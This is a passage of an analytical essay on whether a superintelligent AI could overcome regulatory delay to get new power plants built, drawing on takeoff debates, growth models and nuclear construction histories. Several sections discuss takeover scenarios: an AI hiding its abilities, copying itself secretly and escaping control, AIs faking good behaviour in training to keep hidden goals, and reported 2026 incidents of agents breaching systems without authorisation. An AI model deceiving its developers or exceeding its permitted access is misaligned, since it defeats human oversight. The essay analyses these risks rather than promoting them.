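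Christiano does accept that institutions could cause a sudden jump. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, and then one day become willing, he thinks a very abrupt change is likely. The same could happen with energy. A country that blocked new reactors for ten years while AIs kept designing them would have a large stock of designs ready when the law changed.

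Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicts nothing unusual until the end, when it will be too late to collect. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones, would greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. AI did become a major programming tool over several years and many models, which fits his forecast. But this hardly counts against Yudkowsky, who had named coding as a lightly regulated field in which he could imagine either stagnation or a big leap. They also disagree less than their tone suggests, since Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

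### The abilities an AI would need

An AI could be "capable enough" in several ways. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter that lists them, Bostrom thinks strategizing would help an AI achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. Social manipulation would win it support and could help it escape human control. Hacking could also help it escape, as well as steal money, hardware and infrastructure. The other three are technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification, which means improving the AI's own intelligence.

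Designing a reactor requires only skill at technology research. Bostrom thinks AIs might have very different mixtures of skills, so an AI that designed a superb reactor might still be very bad at persuading a county board to approve it. A superintelligence would by definition be good at both, but the first AI to design a good reactor might not be a superintelligence.

One ability can also lead to the others. Bostrom suggests that an AI with strong AI research skills could build its own social skills. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant adds that an AI good at technology could make money if it had a basic ability to get by in the economy. With plenty of money and ordinary human social skills, it could then recruit AI researchers to improve it. This second route depends on customers and employees, so it would take time and leave much more evidence than self-improvement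 on computers the AI already controlled.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people don't need to know which route the AI would take to predict that it would succeed, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. They also argue that an AI without a body could get physical work done by paying or deceiving people.

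The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If the program has to start without its queen, rooks and bishops, the beginner has a fair chance. People would start with control of the land, the factories and the police. How much that advantage would help them depends on what the AI is trying to do.

### A power plant is hard to hide

A new power plant is one of the least promising things to build without permission. It is large and stays in one place for decades. Hundreds of people have to work on it, suppliers have to deliver heavy parts, and it earns nothing until customers buy its output.

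An AI could cheat at some of the steps towards building a plant like ARC, but the gains would be small. It could forge a licence, but the agency would know it had never issued one. It could break into the grid operator's computers and move the project to the front of the interconnection queue. Engineers would still have to build the connection, and they would probably ask why nobody had studied it. Even if the plant started producing electricity, the police could go to the site and shut it down. As long as the state functions, ignoring the rules seems a worse plan for a commercial plant than following them.

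One reply is that an AI trying to take control has no need to sell electricity. It needs some to run its computers, but the existing grid supplies that to any paying customer. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI hides its abilities from its developers and builds a secret version of itself elsewhere on the internet. That version steals computer chips and runs experiments until it becomes superintelligent. None of this requires a new power plant. If the AI later took over, there would be no licensing office left to stop it from building as many plants as it liked.

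This reply is sound, but it abandons the claim that an AI could get a new power source built quickly while governments are still in charge. It also depends on an AI being able to develop other inventions, such as Yudkowsky's nanosystem, without attracting attention. Somebody or something would have to carry out the laboratory work for a nanosystem, using equipment that suppliers can trace. People might never notice if that work took a week, but they would have a good chance of finding out if it took five years and many failed attempts. As Epoch AI complains, hardly anyone tries to estimate such things.

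### Whether more intelligence helps with long plans

An AI that spent years working through front companies and hired staff would need to be very good at long-range strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with such strategy. They assume for the sake of argument that an AI could far outperform present-day people in many fields, but like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect its opponents to have powerful AI tools too.

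They distinguish short-term work, which others can judge on its merits once it is finished, from long-term strategy, which nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried it out. Designing a reactor is short-term work, while getting the world to build it is closer to strategy. Their examples of what a takeover might require include setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.

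Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer, because small unpredictable events add up. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules of thumb over several days, but their advantage fades in longer forecasts. They find a similar pattern in Swedish army tests of men who later entered various professions. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, the heads of large companies 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they say, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

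The Swedish figures are weak evidence. In the Alignment Forum comments on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, one reader cites a study of the same data in which more able chief executives ran larger firms and earned more, though the effect was modest. The army test results also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what would happen with a superintelligence, which would be far outside that range.

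Another commenter disputes the argument about unpredictability. Weather has no lasting upward trend, but wealth and technology have grown for a very long time, and whoever accumulates them can use them however events turn out. This seems the better objection. An AI trying to get a reactor built could collect money and allies and revise its plan every hour, without having to foresee who will sit on a county board in eight years. Human planners do this too, but more slowly and with less information.

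Barak and Edelman also doubt that companies will find it easy to train AIs to plan over long periods. Suppose an AI in training receives a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then (1 − *p*)^*H*, or about 0.7% if *p* is 1% and *H* is 500, so the AI learns nothing from nearly every attempt. They conclude that the most useful AIs will learn from short tasks and will have no long-term goals by default. When they wrote this, training by reward had succeeded mainly in games. Companies have since used it to train agents for long programming tasks, so the obstacle is less severe than it looked.

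Long-term goals might also arise by accident. An AI that had acquired one would have a reason to do well in training, so that its developers would leave the goal alone. A commenter on *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* gives about a 25% chance that this becomes a serious problem soon enough to matter and that simple fixes don't solve it. Edelman replies that it would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat the essay's argument. If it happened only occasionally, people would still have plenty of trustworthy AIs on their side, though they would need some way to tell which ones those were.

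Unpredictability undermines plans that take years, such as getting a power plant built lawfully, much more than plans that take days. The essay therefore gives a decent reason to doubt that an AI could use superior cunning to get a reactor through a decade of hearings and elections. It is less convincing against Yudkowsky's AI, which waits quietly and then acts all at once. A reader of the essay points out that an AI has to find only one strategy that works.

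### What AI agents did without permission in 2026

Some AI agents have already ignored limits that people set for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions on real computer systems across 10 of 122 runs.

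An AI evidently does not need to be superintelligent to ignore rules, since these agents were far from it. A rule that relies on the AI's cooperation is therefore a weak safeguard, whatever the AI was meant to do. This makes it less safe to assume that an AI working for a reactor developer would send the regulator only honest data.

The incidents don't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a patient AI very well, because the agents acted even though they couldn't hide it. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Agents with such a limited aim have little reason to wait for a better moment, so the case is weak evidence of how an AI with a long-term plan would behave. It suggests that careless AIs will cause visible trouble before any careful one takes over, which would give governments some warning they could act on.

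The incidents are much weaker evidence about building things. Once a program has access to a computer system, it can act within seconds and without anyone's help. A construction site needs several hundred people to work for years, and they can stop if they aren't paid or a sheriff orders them to leave. An agent that could break into computers might steal enough money to hire them, but it would then have to keep the project going under a false name while inspectors, suppliers and neighbours asked who owned it.

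## The view that competition would force institutions to give way

Competition might get a superintelligence's inventions built without the AI having to outwit anyone. If a technology makes its owners much richer or better armed, a country that refuses it will fall behind the countries that accept it, and its government will either change its mind or lose influence. Firms face the same pressure, because they lose customers to rivals with lower costs. On this view, officials who say no today would say yes within a few years because they could see what they were losing by refusing. The argument applies to an aligned AI as much as to a misaligned one, since it doesn't assume that the AI has superhuman powers of persuasion or commits a crime.

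People who make this argument are mostly thinking of AI itself, or of robots that AI controls. A reactor would give competitors a different kind of advantage, so the argument may not apply to it.

### Arms control or nuclear energy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine reasons why AI might fail to bring explosive growth, beginning with regulation, which they take seriously. Training advanced AI requires so much hardware that governments can find and restrict it. Copyright law could cut developers off from data, and legislators could forbid hospitals and courts to use AI without human supervision. Large, visible failures might also frighten people into acting.

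But they expect the incentives on the other side to be stronger. AI that could replace most workers would be worth far more than any recent invention, and it might give a country an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore think efforts to restrain AI will look more like nuclear arms control than the regulation of nuclear energy. A country that turns down a nuclear power station can get its electricity some other way. Governments do coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread anyway.

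Restrictions on AI also get harder to enforce as software improves. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two estimates for image-recognition programs, one that the computing power needed for a given result halves every 9 months and another that it halves every 16. If it halved every year, a system that needs a giant data centre today would need about a thousandth of the hardware in ten years, and inspectors would have far more sites to watch. This part of the argument does not apply to power plants, which don't get smaller every year and so don't become harder for inspectors to find.

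Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is "unlikely" to block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. That is a sizeable chance that regulation would hold growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation may cause shorter delays, so a ten-year delay would be consistent with their forecast.

### What the English export bans show

Few technologies have promised to multiply a country's output, so history offers little guidance. Erdil and Besiroglu think the closest precedents are the first farming methods and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. To stop other countries from copying its industries, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Drawing on the historian David Jeremy, Erdil and Besiroglu report that smugglers still took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the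 1780s to the 1840s. By then the bans looked futile, and the government repealed them.

These bans were meant to keep a technology from foreigners who wanted it, while England willingly used the machines itself. Institutional delay usually means that a country hesitates to use a technology itself. The episode is therefore decent evidence that the design for a better reactor would reach any government that wanted one, but it does not show that an unwilling government would change its mind.

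The United States is now trying something similar with AI chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before exporting advanced American chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round earlier restrictions by using computers abroad. American officials are also investigating possible chip smuggling, so evasion is still a concern, as it was for England. But the modern restrictions may last longer, because nobody can build an advanced chip from memory the way a mechanic who had worked on a spinning machine could build another one.

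### How Binder gets a yearly doubling

The competition argument depends on how much a country would gain by allowing a new technology. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate this gain for general automation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes an AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no superintelligence and no other new technology. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since a system able to do every remote job would have the skills to control machinery. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works around the clock.

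Binder uses the American government's tables of what industries buy from each other to estimate how fast an economy staffed by robots could grow. The latest full set is for 2017 and covers 402 industries. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might show how much electricity, ore and machining the smelters need. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points.

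Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be free to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, nearly all output could go into further expansion. An imaginary economy with only one product shows how this works. Let *r* be the amount that one unit of machinery produces in a year, after paying for its own upkeep, and let *s* be the share of this that the owners reinvest. The stock of machinery then doubles every

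ln 2 / (*s* × *r*) years,

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *r* is 0.7 and the owners reinvest everything, doubling takes about a year.

Binder does a similar calculation for all 402 industries together, using the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. He also gets a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years once he allows for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of total output. If people kept half of everything for themselves, output would still double every 20 months.

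These figures describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output, because it has few robots and not enough machine tools to make more. Electricity would be one of the slower industries to grow, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

Forethought, a research organisation that interviewed Binder for its podcast, summarises his result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". That is believable for rules that raise costs, since a tenfold rise in the price of robots makes little difference. This reasoning doesn't cover a rule that forbids the factory altogether.

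### "Someone would say yes"

Binder agrees that new technologies take time to spread, but he thinks this can only postpone the boom. He expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because a firm would take them on much as it hires skilled staff. He also calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting what the world will look like in 2070, but a government that has to respond to the boom would find three extra years just as useful whether they began in 2030 or in 2050.

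Binder also expects regulation to slow the robots down, but thinks stopping them would be very hard. If one American state bans them, investors will build in a neighboring one. If the United States refuses and China accepts, China will soon have a much larger industrial base. With output doubling every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Even if both countries refused, they would have to keep every other country from ever giving in to the temptation, and Binder thinks at least one would give in.

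This claim is strong because it needs only one government to accept the power source. Suppose fifty governments each have a 90% chance of refusing and decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But governments watch each other and react to the same accidents, so their decisions are not independent. If all fifty always reached the same decision, the chance of all of them refusing would be 90%. The real chance falls somewhere between these extremes, and Binder does not discuss where.

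A willing country must also have the means to act. A small country with permissive laws would probably have to import its chips, and the new American rule shows that a supplier can impose conditions on their export. Binder's claim that an automated economy "could be built almost anywhere" may eventually be true, but seems too optimistic for the first few years.

He also gives a reason to expect less resistance later. Needing citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep governments accountable. A government with robots to do both jobs could ignore its people, as some rulers with oil wealth already do. A county board can block a power plant only while the state respects its decision, so full automation might remove some veto players without persuading them. But this could happen only after robots were widespread, so it does not explain how the first robot factories would get permission.

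### Why competition did not rescue nuclear power

Competition does not always beat regulation. Nuclear power stalled in many rich countries at once, even though any of them could have gained an advantage over the rest by continuing to build. Some countries did continue, but the others felt no great need to follow.

One explanation is that competition puts little pressure on the people who make the decisions. An official who refuses a licence does not bear the loss of the electricity that the plant would have produced. Voters don't notice that their bills would have been lower. The loss affects the government only indirectly, when factories leave or tax revenue falls short, and by then it is hard to trace to one decision. Yudkowsky's point about open borders, that governments can all make the same mistake without coordinating, applies here too.

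People who hold this view can answer that nuclear energy was never valuable enough to test their theory. The reasons for its high cost are in dispute, but no rich country became poor or defenceless because it stopped building reactors. A government that refused a technology that doubled output every year would see the consequences before the next election. This is a fair answer, but it means that most historical evidence cannot test the theory, since governments have almost never had the chance to refuse a gain of that size.

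Erdil and Besiroglu admit the gap. Among their open questions is how the value of a technology affects the delay that regulation causes, and whether the relationship follows a power law. In its simplest form, that would mean

delay = *c* / *V*^*a*,

where *V* is the technology's value and *c* and *a* are constants. Suppose that an ordinary technology waits 20 years for permission. If *a* is 0.5, a technology worth 100 times as much waits 2 years. If *a* is only 0.1, it still waits almost 13. Erdil and Besiroglu have no estimate of *a*, and without one the size of the gain tells us only that valuable technologies probably wait less.

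### Whether one power source is a big enough prize

Erdil and Besiroglu side with the sceptics on fusion. They expect fusion reactors to be economically valuable but not to bring explosive growth, even if they became practical and cheap. They argue that labour is unlike other things an economy needs, because a country can already build more power plants by investing some of its output but cannot build more workers that way. Unlike a better reactor, AI would remove that limit.

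A new reactor would bring a much smaller gain, as a rough calculation shows. If a country spends 4% of its output on electricity and the reactor halves that cost, the country saves 2% of its output, which is about one year of ordinary growth. Cheap power would also make some new industries possible, so the true gain would be larger, but it would have to be fifty times the 2% saving to match one of Binder's doublings. A government could refuse such a reactor for a decade without risking the country's survival, as many did with nuclear power.

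The calculation changes if the reactor arrives during the boom that Binder describes, when countries would be competing to expand their industry and electricity would be one of the constraints. Binder thinks that an economy that declined to burn fossil fuels would have to run on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants. At today's costs, its output would double in closer to two years than one. After four years, an economy that doubles every year is 16 times its original size, while one that doubles every two years is only 4 times. A cheap reactor that closed this gap would make the country's economy four times as large by then as it would otherwise have been, an advantage that governments would care a great deal about.

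A country willing to burn gas would gain much less from the reactor, and this shows a general weakness in the argument. Competition creates pressure for more electricity, which officials can relieve by approving whichever source is quickest. They might waive the rules for gas turbines or solar farms and leave the reactor's application waiting. To benefit from competition, the new design has to beat the best alternative that already has permission, which gets harder with every year of hearings.

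### Restraint by AI companies in 2026

The events of 2026 were a small test of whether the competition argument holds for AI itself. Several companies held back while their rivals carried on. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after a security overhaul, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

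Anthropic then postponed the main training of its next model from November to January but continued smaller experiments. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if the company's security is not good enough by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day the six-week delay was announced, as the article's Chinese version, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, reports. If competition were as harsh as the argument assumes, they should have fallen. The rise is only weak evidence against the argument, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major stock index. The delay was also short. A leading company can probably withstand six weeks, but this does not show that it could withstand two years.

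OpenAI's caution also has a simpler explanation. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if an AI is unsafe enough to cost its developer more than it earns, the developer will want to slow down out of self-interest, without any coordination. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has good commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Its pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether it would give up a model that was profitable and dangerous only to others.

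The AI companies themselves don't expect voluntary restraint to last. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that each company could in theory slow down whenever it liked, but that the proposals depend on the companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation. OpenAI wants common rules because it thinks a cautious company would otherwise lose to a reckless one. It has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, since competition law might treat the companies as a cartel.

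By the end of November the requests had become more specific. Amodei suggested that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. If he is right, asking for regulation is a way for large companies to compete with small ones.

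### A president who refused to slow down

The US government has so far responded as the competition argument predicts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that two days after the laboratories called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes his refusal to rivalry with China and describes Congress as divided and inactive. Eleven weeks after the first call, there were still no new laws.

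Trump repeated his position in November at a summit in Shenzhen, where he said he would not allow anyone to "stifle" superintelligence. Business Standard also quotes him as opposing "robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation", which would leave more room for American laws. China's position differs from his more than the argument would suggest. President Xi Jinping has called for open cooperation on AI, and China wants a greater role in governing it worldwide, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi may be trying to restrain the leader in a race that China is losing, but the offer at least makes it harder to assume that China would reject every limit.

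The refusal to regulate AI is poor evidence about power plants because an AI company can train and sell a new model unless a government passes a law against it, while a reactor developer needs a licence first. Deadlock in Congress therefore lets the AI company go ahead but keeps the reactor developer waiting. To speed up the reactor, competition with China would have to make politicians change existing rules and, in some cases, overrule the local boards that enforce them.

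### When accidents lead to regulation

Competition can also produce the opposition that later slows a technology down. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list deliberate slowdown as a possible bottleneck. They argue that public backlash, accidents and regulation affect one another. An accident makes people more hostile to AI, and governments respond with licences, compulsory tests and stricter liability. They cite research in which people favoured regulating AI even when told that this might delay its benefits. A large enough accident might make further progress politically or commercially impossible, even though engineers still knew how to achieve it.

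Genewein and colleagues weigh this against what Allan Dafoe, a co-author, calls "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that states that adopt powerful technologies tend to survive and expand, while states that resist them lose influence or disappear. They do not decide which force is stronger. Dafoe's idea concerns which states survive in the long run. Because a state can turn down a useful technology for decades before it suffers much, the idea gives little indication of how long a licensing office could keep resisting.

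The two forces can also work against each other within a single race. A company or country that fears losing its lead has less time for testing, which makes accidents more likely, and each accident strengthens the case for regulation. In 2026 the misbehaviour of AI agents led companies to pause and ask for laws, but Congress didn't pass any. A reactor would have less room for error. If a government rushed the first plant through its safety checks to keep up with a rival and the plant failed, people would distrust every later plant of the same design, and perhaps the AI's other inventions too.

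## How long a new power source takes, and why

How much time an AI could save by getting past institutions depends on how much of a power plant's delay they cause. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant yet, so the best measurements come from fission. Fission plants face stricter safety rules than ARC or Orion will, so these measurements probably overstate how much institutions would delay fusion. Otherwise the comparison is fair, because both kinds of plant are large, complicated and mostly assembled on site.

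### Two American reactor projects

Southern Nuclear, which runs the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied for early site permits for two more reactors in August 2006. Work on the site began in 2009, according to the federal statistics agency, EIA (2024). The company received its licence to build and operate the reactors in February 2012, according to S&P Global (2024). CleanTechnica's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 Begins Commercial Operation* (2024) reports that the owners expected to spend $14 billion and to have Unit 3 running in 2016 and Unit 4 in 2017. Unit 3 started in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late. The reactors cost the owners $31 billion. Westinghouse, the original contractor, had paid them another $3.7 billion to leave the project, which brings the total close to $35 billion, according to AP's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed in Georgia*.

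Getting permission took five and a half of the almost 18 years between the first application and the start of Unit 4, or 31%. On the original schedule it would have taken about half of the total, and its share fell only because construction took so much longer than planned.

NuScale, an Oregon company founded in 2007, wanted to make small reactors in a factory and install several side by side. After about nine years of design work, it applied for certification, a federal approval of the design that later buyers could rely on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety review in August 2020, within its 42-month schedule (NRC, 2020). The commission took another 29 months to certify the design by regulation (NRC, *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification*, 2023).

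By then NuScale no longer wanted to build the certified design. It had raised each reactor's output from 50 to 77 megawatts and had to apply again, as World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking* reports. The commission approved the larger version in May 2025, according to NRC's *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents*. Even with a certified design, the buyer still needs a licence for a particular site before starting to build.

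The first buyer was going to be UAMPS, a group of local utilities in the western United States that had launched its project in 2015. It planned to have six reactors running at Idaho National Laboratory by 2029. In January 2023 the target price of the electricity rose to $89 per megawatt-hour. The nuclear blogger Yurman gives the 2021 price as $58, while NRECA, an association of electric cooperatives, gives the earlier target as $55. NRECA's *NuScale and UAMPS End SMR Project* (2023) also reports that the estimated construction cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion. Too few utilities signed up. In November 2023 the partners ended the project, two months before they were due to apply for the site licence, according to UAMPS's *Project archive*. The federal government had promised the project $1.4 billion and paid out $232 million, according to Bloomberg's *First US Small Nuke Project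 Canceled After Costs Climb 53%* (2023).

| Project | Period | What happened | Kind of delay | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle | Aug 2006 – Feb 2012 | Site permits and licence (site work from 2009) | Permission | 66 |
| Vogtle | Feb 2012 – Jul 2023 | Building Unit 3 | Construction | 137 |
| Vogtle | Jul 2023 – Apr 2024 | Finishing Unit 4 | Construction | 9 |
| NuScale | 2007 – Dec 2016 | Developing the first design | Design | about 110 |
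| NuScale | Dec 2016 – Aug 2020 | Application and safety review | Permission | 44 |
| NuScale | Aug 2020 – Jan 2023 | Certification rule (company enlarges the design) | Permission | 29 |
| NuScale | Jan 2023 – May 2025 | Review of the larger design | Permission | 29 |
| NuScale in Utah | Jan 2023 – Nov 2023 | Price rises, too few buyers, project ends | Finance | 10 |

No regulator refused NuScale anything, but the reviews may still have contributed to the failure in Utah. Yurman attributes much of the price rise to the cost of steel, concrete and key components. A project with its permits by 2019 could have ordered these before they became so expensive. Whether ordering earlier would have saved the project is a guess.

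NuScale's engineers improved their reactor during its long review, and then had to submit a second application for the new design. A superintelligence would have a worse version of this problem. If it found a better design every week, it would eventually have to submit a reactor that it expected to surpass within days.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

The dates show how long a licence took, but a regulator can also slow a project during construction by ordering changes or holding up the crews. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of cost. Cost and construction time tend to rise together, partly because a longer build means owners pay more interest before the plant has electricity to sell. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 65% of the total cost of American reactors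 begun in the mid-1970s.

Their own analysis leaves interest out. They compared 107 American plants to see whether builders got better with practice. Engineers usually assume that the cost of a plant is proportional to *x*^(−*b*), where *x* is the total capacity built so far. The learning rate is then

1 − 2^(−*b*),

which is the fraction by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. One widely used guideline for new reactors assumes 6%. Eash-Gates and colleagues found −115%, which means that each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. They suspected that the average might hide some designs that had become cheaper, so they looked separately at the four most common ones. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. A first-of-a-kind plant is supposed to cost more than its successors, but in American nuclear power it often cost less.

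Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 items. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of it. IFP, an American think tank, cites this figure to argue that regulation made plants more burdensome to build. The figure fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. In 1988, the underlying database's compilers attributed the increase to new safety rules, but also to designers' reactions to those rules, too little time between engineering and construction, rework, and low morale, without saying how much each contributed.

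Eash-Gates and colleagues did estimate how much each cause contributed to the rising cost of one component, the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspectors and procedures that interrupted the work, and another 30% to research and development. They attribute the remaining 40% or so to crews getting slower for reasons not directly tied to regulation, such as missing tools.

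The true share due to safety regulation could be higher than 30%. Much of the cost in the research category comes from a steel shell five times as thick as before. Westinghouse adopted it as part of a design that could cool itself in an emergency, partly for safety and partly to simplify the plant. The containment building is also a small sample, making up only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

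The crews' slowness is easier to document. Workers interviewed at the time said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials had not arrived, too many people were in the same space, or one trade's schedule clashed with another's. At Vogtle and a similar project in South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume.

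Poor coordination causes this sort of delay, so it doesn't fit neatly into the dispute between people who blame physical limits and people who blame the need for permission. Pouring concrete doesn't inherently take 13 times longer in Georgia, and no official has to approve a better delivery schedule. A superintelligence might be very good at coordination, but it would have to run the site or at least have managers who followed its advice. That would require one contractor's agreement and no change in the law.

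Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, estimate the regulator's share of the delay itself. They start from two cost models of a large American reactor entering service in 1987, a well-run project that took 72 months to build and a typical one that took 98. They then work out who could have caused the extra 26 months:

| Who caused the overrun | Share of extra time | Months | Share of extra cost |
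|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment suppliers | 40.1% | 10.4 | 11.2% |
| Designers and managers | 27.8% | 7.2 | 40.6% |
| Construction firms | 19.1% | 5.0 | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 13.0% | 3.4 | 22.2% |

These figures come from a stylised model, and Forsyth and colleagues warn that the results change with its assumptions. One assumption seems to overstate the regulator's effect, because it attributes to regulation all the work that crews had to redo when a design was incomplete. But the comparison also leaves out a good deal of regulation, since the well-run project had to obey the same rules as the typical one, and it excludes the years before construction began. The model therefore estimates that building a reactor as competently as the best American firms did in 1987 would have saved over two years. It cannot show how fast those firms would have built with no regulator.

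### Whether other countries did better

If the same kind of reactor becomes more expensive in one country and cheaper in another, physics can't be the whole explanation. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, again excluding interest. The United States was an outlier: costs rose much more slowly in many of the other countries, and in South Korea they fell throughout. The researchers conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, but they do not estimate how much regulation contributed. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, suggests that South Korea benefited from importing proven designs and from having a single utility that designs, builds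 and owns every plant.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the data are too favorable to nuclear power, and that leaving out interest hides much of what makes reactors a risky investment. They say the French figures omit €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and that with full interest the total would be €106 billion instead of €73 billion. South Korea is the only country where costs appear to have fallen in the modern era, and its figures come from the utility, without an independent audit. Koomey and colleagues would also ignore the falling costs of the earliest American reactors, which were much smaller than later ones.

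The objection about interest is strong for anyone concerned with delay, because interest is the part of the cost that grows while a project waits. The doubts about South Korea also make it risky to cite that country as proof that better institutions make reactors cheap. But the critics agree that institutions matter. They say each country's cost trend depends on its institutional, social, legal and technological circumstances. If they are right, a superintelligence would do better to choose a country carefully than to expect reactors to be built at the same speed everywhere.

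Both sides also agree that the American nuclear industry was already struggling before the Three Mile Island accident. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the country's cancelled nuclear projects were cancelled before it happened. Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* reports that construction costs rose by 190% among reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Afterwards, costs and building times rose sharply for most unfinished plants, but the Breakthrough Institute points out that St. Lucie 2 in Florida took only six years to build. It had the same federal regulator as plants that took twice as long, so the regulator cannot account for all of the difference.

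### The lighter rules for fusion

A fusion developer in the United States avoids much of what NuScale went through. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners chose, from three options, to regulate fusion by extending the rules for radioactive by-products, which also cover particle accelerators, according to Nuclear News' *NRC opens comment period for fusion regulatory changes* (2026). Fusion plants therefore don't count as "utilization facilities", the legal category for fission reactors. Mondaq's *Fusion Update NRC Publishes Proposed Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* explains that fusion is treated differently because it is less dangerous, since a fusion machine cannot melt down.

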